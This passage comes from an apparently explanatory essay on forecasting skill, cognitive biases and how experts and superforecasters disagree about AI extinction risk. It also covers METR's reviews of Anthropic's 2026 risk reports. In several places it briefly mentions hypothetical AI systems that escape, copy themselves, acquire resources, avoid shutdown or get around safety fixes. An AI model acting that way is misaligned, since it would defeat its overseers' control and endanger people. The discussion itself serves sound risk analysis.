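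Some forecasters did better than others. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain as much as they can with one big theory, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas. The foxes were less overconfident.

The experts' failures left open whether anyone could forecast politics reliably. In 2011, a research agency of the American intelligence services started a tournament to find out. Five university-based groups competed to make the most accurate forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led with colleagues, won two years in a row. The questions came from the agency, not the researchers. One was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012.

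Mellers and colleagues analysed 743 volunteers who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.30, compared with 0.53 for someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. On a typical day, 75% of their forecasts leaned the right way. Luck can't explain the differences between them, because the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed stayed well apart for the rest of the two years.

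| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| How often people updated a forecast | .49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | .30 |
| Working in a team | .30 |
| Fluid intelligence (a pattern-completion test) | .23 |
| Political knowledge (two tests combined) | .22 |
| Training in probability | .17 |
| Cognitive reflection | .15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking (AOT) | .10 |

### Does ability matter much?

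The correlation of .23 between fluid intelligence and accuracy looks small. It means that if you pick two of these forecasters at random, the one with the higher intelligence score is also the more accurate about 57% of the time.

But these people were unusually able to begin with. They all had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average score on the cognitive reflection test (2.10 out of three) nearly matched that of students at MIT (2.18). As with the researchers at a leading laboratory, this narrow range weakens the correlation. If their abilities were half as spread out as the general population's, a correlation of .23 among them would correspond to

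(.23 × 2) ÷ √(.23² × 2² + 1 − .23²) = .46 ÷ 1.08 ≈ .43

in the population. Nobody measured how spread out they really were, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the figure in the table probably understates how much intelligence helps. Anyone choosing forecasters from the general public should care about ability. Anyone choosing among highly educated volunteers would learn more from how they work.

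Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. The correlation between accuracy and scores on the pattern-completion test fell from .22 for the first 50 questions to .10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues suggest that practice partly makes up for differences in ability. This is plausible, but the early and late questions were about different events, which could also explain the drop. People who attempted more questions were no more accurate, so practice must involve more than the number of questions answered.

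### Changing one's mind, and saying one would

Frequent updating had the strongest link with accuracy (.49), but this is partly because of the scoring. A forecaster's score on a question was averaged over all the days it was open, so someone who returned after a month could use information that nobody had at the start, and would usually score better than someone who never came back. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast, the benefit of updating disappeared, while intelligence, knowledge, training and teamwork still predicted accuracy. The link therefore mostly reflects keeping up with the news and acting on it, which is a valuable habit in an adviser but doesn't mean that frequent updaters had better insight at the outset.

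Actively open-minded thinking is supposed to underlie this habit, but its correlation with accuracy was only .10. It no longer predicted accuracy significantly once the researchers controlled for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork. Almost everyone in the project scored high on it (the average was 5.91 out of seven), which makes any effect harder to detect. The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of the disposition, since scores had a correlation of just .05 with how often people changed their forecasts.

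People who described themselves as foxes weren't significantly more accurate either. This is only weak evidence against Tetlock's earlier finding, because the researchers asked a single question and people may misjudge their own thinking style.

Intelligence, political knowledge and actively open-minded thinking together had a correlation of .31 with forecasting accuracy. Adding training, teamwork, updating and time spent raised the correlation to .64, which accounts for 41% of the variance. These personal traits were therefore useful but far from sufficient, and most of the variance remained unexplained even with the other factors added.

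### What training and teams add

Intelligent people may forecast well for many reasons, including enjoying the work and so spending more time on it. The effects of training and teamwork are easier to interpret because the project randomly assigned people to training and teams, as Mellers and others described in 2014.

The training taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates, and to use statistical models where they existed. It also warned them about wishful thinking and hindsight. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied the training over four years of tournaments. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11%, a modest gain that would bring a score of 0.30 down to about 0.27 or 0.28.

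Teams helped more than training did. Groups of about 15 people shared articles on a website, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning. If equal numbers of people worked in teams and alone, the correlation of .30 means that those in teams were about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate, compared with an equivalent of about 0.35 for training. Groups often make judgement worse, for example when everyone defers to the first opinion. The project had coached its teams to demand good evidence and offer constructive criticism, so we can't assume that a committee of clever people without that coaching would gain as much.

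After the first year, the project also moved the top 2% of its forecasters, the first superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues left them out of the main analysis, but including them didn't change the results.

### Does training carry over?

Forecasting training improved forecasting, the skill it taught. A harder test is whether a lesson about bias still works months later, on problems that look different.

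Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video about biases such as anchoring and confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports one's view). The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% both times. People also improved on kinds of problems the training hadn't covered.

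Still, those people knew that they were taking part in a study of decision-making. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), 290 graduate students solved a business case without being told that it was connected to the training. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Students who had already had the training were 29% less likely to choose the inferior answer, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. This is encouraging, but it is one case in a classroom, and the timing of the students' courses, rather than random assignment, determined who had the training first.

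There are good reasons to doubt that such lessons usually transfer to other problems. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1986 study in which a 40-hour course in formal logic left students no better at the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards could prove a rule wrong. They also cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and others in which intelligence analysts, who assess uncertain evidence for a living, were more susceptible to framing than college students. Years of practice may not help much without feedback. Analysts often make forecasts too vague to score, so they seldom find out which of their habits work.

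### Changing the page instead of the person

Another approach is to present the evidence better instead of trying to change people. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tried this with Dan Kahan's task about skin cream and gun control. They gave 1,000 American adults the same figures in two forms: Kahan's table, and a pair of equal-length number lines, one for each group, with the shares of good and bad results in different colours. The number lines let people compare the proportions without doing any division.

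Accuracy was 75% higher with the number lines than with the table. Since people got about half the problems right overall, that means roughly 37% with the table and 64% with the lines. The lines helped whether or not the topic was political, and whether the data supported or contradicted people's politics. They therefore improved accuracy in general, which isn't the same as reducing bias. Gustafsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that printing the percentages in the table mainly helped people when the correct answer was unwelcome to them.

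Yu and Opfer also looked for motivated numeracy, Kahan's finding that the political gap widens with number skills. They found it when they grouped people by their prior beliefs about gun control, but not when they grouped them by political identity. This fits the suggestion that prior beliefs, and not only party loyalty, explain some of Kahan's result. However, the participants were paid online workers, not a representative sample, and Yu and Opfer registered their plan only after collecting data from 429 of them. Their study therefore doesn't outweigh the larger one by Stagnaro and colleagues.

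### Months, not decades

The questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 109 days on average, and none stayed open for longer than 418. Within that range, people who were good at the short questions tended to be good at the longer ones, and mostly the same traits and habits predicted accuracy on both.

Tetlock's experts looked up to five years ahead and did much worse, but they were different people answering different questions under different conditions, so we can't use the two studies to work out how fast accuracy fades with time. There is very little evidence about forecasts that look more than a few years ahead. The average volunteer answered 121 questions in two years and could regularly see where she had gone wrong, but a forecaster who gives a probability for an event in 2070 may never find out how good her estimate was, and neither may the people deciding whether to trust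 her. Nobody has yet been able to check whether skill at short-run questions carries over to estimates of the danger from AI, whether those estimates come from superforecasters or from an AI system trained on short-run questions.

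## Why is catastrophic risk hard for able people to judge?

Ability helps people work through the arguments about human extinction, but they can't correct their estimates by checking them against events, as the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project could with their forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster says there is no chance of extinction this year and another says 10%. If the year passes safely, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0 and 0.02. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score them. Any score people can observe will therefore favour the lower estimate, whether or not it was sensible.

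Extinction also has no useful base rate. Even for lesser catastrophes, the record is often too short to rule out a high risk. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 81 years since 1945, but even with a 3.7% risk every year, there would have been about a 5% chance of avoiding one for that long. For AI systems far more capable than people, there is no record at all. Forecasters can use the record of something similar, but people who disagree about AI disagree about whether to compare it to earlier technologies, which have never wiped out humanity, or to humans, who have wiped out many less capable species.

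With so little data, rival models of the danger can explain the past equally well. A run of small accidents, each followed by a fix, is evidence that fixing works if AI is an ordinary technology. But if AI systems will come to pursue their own goals, the same run may be a warning, because the fixes could fail once the systems are capable enough to get around them. As with the study of the handgun ban, two people can follow the rules of probability and still interpret the same evidence differently.

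*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reasonably argues that this difficulty is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and NASA still had to decide. Rough probabilities from experts are better than none when inaction is also a choice. But the engineers could at least examine damaged seals from earlier flights.

### Four biases and how they have held up

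Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could destroy humanity, asked in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) which known biases would do the most harm to judgments of catastrophic risk. He noted that there were no experiments yet on how people think about extinction, so he had to extrapolate from experiments on other subjects. Four of the biases he discusses matter most.

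Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky cites a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors correlated strongly with newspaper coverage (.85 and .89). He suggests that people underrate the risk of extinction because nobody has ever seen it happen. Films about murderous robots might have the opposite effect, although humanity usually wins in them.

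Later research supports a narrower version of this. In 2012, Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Florian Steinmann found that people's judgements about causes of death most closely matched the number of cases they could recall among people they knew. Media coverage mattered very little. If the same is true of AI, having no personal experience of an AI disaster should lower people's estimates of the risk more than films raise them, but that is a guess.

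The conjunction fallacy, the mistake in the Linda problem, is judging a detailed story more probable than a vague one. Yudkowsky describes an experiment at a forecasting conference in which one group of professional analysts gave a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in American-Soviet relations a higher probability than another group gave a break for any reason. The bias has held up well, and Burgoyne and colleagues' participants got most such problems wrong in 2021. Yudkowsky overstates this a little when he writes that the bias has survived every attempt to disprove it, because asking how many people out of 100 fit each description often makes the error much rarer.

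People tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a story will happen, which can distort judgements of AI in either direction. A vivid story in which an AI system escapes, copies itself and builds a weapon needs every step to happen. A reassurance can also depend on many steps, for example that developers will notice the danger, agree on a remedy, apply it everywhere and keep applying it. If seven steps each have a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all seven do is only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The bias therefore favours whichever side tells the more detailed story. Multiplying the probabilities corrects for this, provided one has listed the steps that are really needed.

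Overconfidence has the strongest support. In a study by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true answer to a general-knowledge question, and 42.6% of the answers fell outside. Training with feedback cut the failures in another group from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. Seven internationally known engineers each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the height at which an embankment's clay foundation would give way, and all seven ranges missed. Bailey's data, which came out eight years after the chapter, show the same problem in careful published physics measurements. Weather forecasters mostly avoid overconfidence, but they get daily feedback.

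Scope neglect means caring roughly as much about a small number of victims as about a large one. In 1993, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In many later surveys, people have offered more for larger benefits, though usually much less than in proportion, and economists dispute how much more they should offer.

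Yudkowsky called for experiments on extinction, and in 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about it. Most wanted to prevent human extinction but didn't consider it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. More considered it uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. The majority view may reflect different values rather than an error. In any case, scope neglect affects how much people care about a risk, not how likely they think it is, so it could explain why few people check an estimate but not why the estimate is wrong.

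These experiments mostly tested students and members of the public on unfamiliar questions. The results make it likely that AI researchers have the same weaknesses, but they don't show how large the resulting errors are, or whether those errors lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk overall.

### A calculation is only as safe as its argument

Some scientists have tried to avoid relying on intuition by calculating the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why a very small result shouldn't be taken at face value. If a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The authors may have used a bad theory, left something out of their model or made a slip in the arithmetic. The full probability is

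P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. However small the calculated risk gets, the total can't fall below P(X | not A) × P(not A).

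A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get. Yet according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any human argument has a far higher chance than that of being wrong.

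The safety analysis of the RHIC, an earlier collider in New York State, shows how a flaw can go unnoticed. Some physicists had wondered whether its collisions might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. An influential paper put the risk below two in a billion per year, partly because cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

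In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even in a universe where most planets don't, so survival alone is weak evidence of safety. After correcting for this, they calculated an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. Finding the flaw didn't show that the danger was real, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

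The weak point in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what this is for the Large Hadron Collider. Someone who already thinks the danger far-fetched can choose a tiny value and get a tiny total, but they then have to defend that value when they use the formula. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil. They argue that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more dangerous than holding it.

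If two arguments for safety each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But arguments that look independent can share a mistake. Lord Kelvin used several calculations to argue that the Earth was no more than about 40 million years old, and none of them allowed for radioactivity, which nobody had discovered yet.

For AI, the correction mostly matters to people with extreme estimates, because many published estimates are far from tiny. A one in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed hardly changes an estimate of 10%. For someone nearly certain of catastrophe, the correction lowers the estimate. If their argument puts the risk at 99%, but they think it has a 20% chance of being flawed and would put the risk at 10% without it, their estimate should be .8 × .99 + .2 × .1 ≈ 81%.

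### Two calculations about bombs

In 1942, some of the best physicists alive had to judge whether their work might end life on Earth. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the rest of the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that this couldn't happen.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case in a report dated 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature they considered, even when they assumed that nitrogen reacted much more readily than it probably does. They still called for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

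Physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States had built its first atomic bombs, made a similar calculation before the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954. They predicted that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of four to eight million tonnes of TNT, but the actual figure was 15 million. The designers had treated lithium-7, one of two kinds of lithium in the fuel, as inert. In the explosion it broke up and helped produce much more fuel for fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and a Japanese fisherman died after it contaminated his boat. Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model, because the physicists understood the theory and calculated correctly but left out a reaction.

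These two famous cases show that outstanding ability, high stakes and a mature science aren't enough to make the chance of error negligible, although we can't use them to estimate how often such calculations fail. The designers of Castle Bravo could correct their model after seeing the explosion, but an equally simple omission in the calculation about the atmosphere would have left nobody alive to correct it.

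### What people stand to gain

People can also lean towards a conclusion because it suits them. A researcher at an AI company has a motive to dismiss the risk, because one who thinks AI might kill everyone may have to give up a large salary, shares and the respect of colleagues, and accept that years of work have made the world more dangerous. But a researcher at an organisation that exists to prevent catastrophe could lose funding, friends and a sense of purpose by deciding that the danger is small.

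There is good evidence from other fields that interests affect judgement. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke. Of the reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that second-hand smoke wasn't harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the industry hired people who already agreed with it.

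In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned students to opposing sides of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and had them guess what the judge had awarded. Students on the injured man's side guessed higher than their opponents, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the case, the gap was less than half as large, and 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when they knew their side beforehand. Having a side changed how students on both sides read the evidence.

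We can only guess how strongly any of this affects beliefs about AI. Ord and colleagues think that the desire to find safety or danger probably biases risk assessments, but they don't measure this effect. Group loyalty may matter as well. "Doomer" and "accelerationist" have become names for camps, and Kahan's theory predicts motivated reasoning when a factual belief marks membership in a group. He also claims that numerate people are more prone to it, but most independent studies haven't found this.

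Selection can make a group's opinions unrepresentative even when nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose 800 able people think the risk from AI is 1% and 200 think it is 20%, so the average is 4.8%. If 2% of the unworried and 30% of the worried go to work on AI safety, the field will have 16 unworried members and 60 worried ones, with an average estimate of 16%. Selection may work the other way at AI companies, if worried people refuse to join. But some people join because they are worried and hope to make the technology safer, so not everyone at a company is necessarily inclined to dismiss the risk.

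### Anthropic's August report

A dispute from 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace an error to a motive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in a public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. A doubling matters under the company's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets a threshold in the policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and can plausibly attribute this to AI.

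A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models then posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

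METR also estimated that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models.

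Anthropic largely accepts the finding. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that the exact speed-up was hard to determine. In early November, the company said in papers for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

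Judging by the published facts, caution about an uncertain number explains the August wording at least as well as self-interest does. Crossing a safety threshold is awkward for a company, but a company about to sell shares can also gain by looking fast. People outside the company made a similar mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

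Outside reviewers could compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing and redo a calculation. They can also find gaps in an argument. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on a February report, the reviewers objected that staff surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. They expected the company to revise the report.

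However, readers depend on reviewers, who depend on the company for access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked under stricter terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their agreement let Anthropic veto publication, though the company removed nothing.

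Even a reviewer with full access to a company can't supply a base rate for catastrophe. People can roughly measure how fast the company's models are improving, but judging whether faster improvement will lead to disaster depends on which competing theory of the danger one accepts. The reviewer may share the company's assumptions about those theories.

### "They are clever but biased"

People who worry about AI can dismiss skeptical researchers as protecting their careers, and skeptics can dismiss the researchers who warn of danger as members of a worried subculture. Both explanations could be true, but neither is evidence about what an advanced AI system would do.

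Bias affects how much weight an expert's opinion deserves. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and an expert tells you it is safe. If she would say this 95% of the time when it is safe and only 30% of the time when it is dangerous, your estimate should fall to about 3.4%. If you then learn that she has a large financial stake and would call a dangerous technology safe 90% of the time, your estimate should rise to about 9.5%. It shouldn't go above 10%, because her assurance is still weak evidence of safety. Similarly, learning that a campaigner would have raised the alarm regardless is a reason to disregard the alarm, not a reason to think the technology is safe.

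An expert's motives matter much less when others can check her argument. If a company's employee finds a real mistake in an argument that AI is dangerous, it is still a mistake regardless of who employs her. Motives matter most when readers have to trust the expert's account, as they do when evidence is redacted.

Yudkowsky, who has a side in this debate, advises people to show that an opponent has the facts wrong before diagnosing a bias. He warns that readers who learn about biases gain a new way to dismiss unwelcome arguments. As an example, he cites his own earlier forecast, which gave a 90% chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he considered that forecast gibberish because he had no basis for such a precise estimate, an objection that would hold even if he had not been biased.

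## Do experts and top forecasters agree about the danger from AI?

In 2022, a group of AI specialists put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at about 3%. A group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, barely narrowed the gap. Experts and superforecasters on a newer panel expect AI to progress at about the same pace, so disagreement about timing no longer seems to explain the whole gap.

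### The 2022 tournament

The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers among the 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, also writing with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but her own table has 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, so Williams must be right.

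The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Then they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read what the other teams had concluded. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing.

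Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each participant gave her own forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Suppose she thinks the risk is 5% but predicts a median of 1% among superforecasters and 4% among experts. Her score depends on those two predictions, and her own 5% doesn't directly earn her anything. She therefore has no financial reason to misreport her own forecast or to think hard about it.

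The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for disasters caused by AI:

| Event and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
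| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The ratio shrinks as the date moves further away, which is a hint that the groups disagree partly about when AI becomes dangerous. But ratios between very small numbers are unreliable. People rarely need to distinguish one in a million from one in 10,000, and the format of a question can greatly change their answers. In a survey of the public that ran alongside the tournament, asking for odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but that it probably affected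 the tournament's participants less. That is likely, but an effect this large could be much smaller among them and still matter.

The experts were more alarmed than the superforecasters about some dangers, but not all. Both groups put extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, where they had a long record to go by. They disagreed again on nuclear war, with nuclear experts putting extinction by 2100 at about 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%. AI and nuclear experts thus each rated the danger in their own field about seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters did. Studying a danger may reveal how bad it is, but the same pattern could arise if people who already worry about a danger are more likely to study it.

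The institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the danger from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowing a lot about AI can't explain why someone expects worse pandemics, so some of the disagreement seems to come from different general views of how fragile the world is.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were ideal reasoners who updated on each new piece of evidence. They think it is less puzzling if people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would never be proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years,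 and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

This fits their explanation, but it fits others too. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far exceeds human ability would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how worried other people are shows a poor grasp of their opinions, not of AI. The superforecasters didn't change their views either, and a theory about the worried participants doesn't explain that.

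Participants had more mundane complaints. In comments under the institute's announcement, one wrote that teammates often took more than a week to reply, by which time he had forgotten the details of the question. Another doubted that written comment threads were adequate for the task. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, was more worried than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. However, he met only a fraction of the participants, and the institute says that its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

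The blog's author, Scott Alexander, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He considered possible excuses for ignoring the result, but didn't think bad incentives or stupid forecasters could explain it. Where there was good data, as on climate change, both groups used it sensibly and gave similar answers. But he suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments about AI for the first time and needed more than a couple of months to absorb them. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, which was as low as he could honestly go.

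### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

The institute tested Alexander's suspicion in a second project in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 worried about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of the people in the worried group.

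The format addressed most of the complaints about the tournament. The project covered a single topic, and pairs of opponents met on video calls every two weeks, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also got a reading list on the dangers of AI and three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

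The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants. The sceptics had little influence on even this small drop. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had started taking AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

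These numbers exaggerate how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are, because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement. The organisers wanted to explain the gap and considered four possible reasons.

The two sides seem to have understood each other's arguments, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for their disagreement. At the end of the project, each side summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries closely matched what the other side had written for itself. The worried participants knew, for example, that sceptics think killing every last human is very hard and distrust long chains of theory. The sceptics knew that the worried participants consider it an unsolved problem to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A few participants did complain that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument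 without appreciating how strong it is. But after 80 hours, it is hard to argue that the sceptics had never heard the case for concern.

Another possibility was that the two sides expected different things to happen in the next few years. In that case, events by 2030 should bring them together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might do this, and collected forecasts on the best 33. For each one, participants said how likely a "yes" was and what they would think about the ultimate question if the answer were yes.

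A rule of probability limits how much such a question can do. A person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried person at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring result. If the result would bring her down to 6.2%, its absence has to push her up to 29.7%, because

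0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later put it at 1% or higher.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, and that if it happened, their estimate of the risk from AI would rise from 0.1% to 1%. It follows that if it didn't happen, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap to about 21.5 points. The two sides would mostly change their estimates in response to different events. The worried group would look for progress in controlling AI systems, while the sceptics would look for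 lethal new technologies or an AI system actually seeking power.

### When, and how bad

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both sides thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the worried group 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to have at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

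The two groups nearly agreed when asked about the next thousand years instead of the next 77. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being. This question covers a wider range of outcomes and a longer period, so it's unclear from these figures how much each change contributed to the agreement. The wider range can't explain all of it, since the sceptics still gave a 1% chance, and the worried group 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100.

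Several sceptics objected to the label. One said that a 1% risk is a high risk, and another that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity is 1% or 25%. In the earlier tournament, too, both groups generally gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide extra money or researchers among the dangers.

The sceptics started their forecasts from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fate of the large mammals that humans drove to extinction. The worried participants were also willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. There are reasons for both attitudes. Long arguments about the future often fail, but someone who waits for a demonstration of the danger will act too late if the first clear one is a disaster.

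*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyzed the arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast and reached a similar result. The two camps there disagreed mainly about what causes what, and much less about moral values. That is mildly encouraging, since evidence can in principle change beliefs about causes.

### Who has been right so far?

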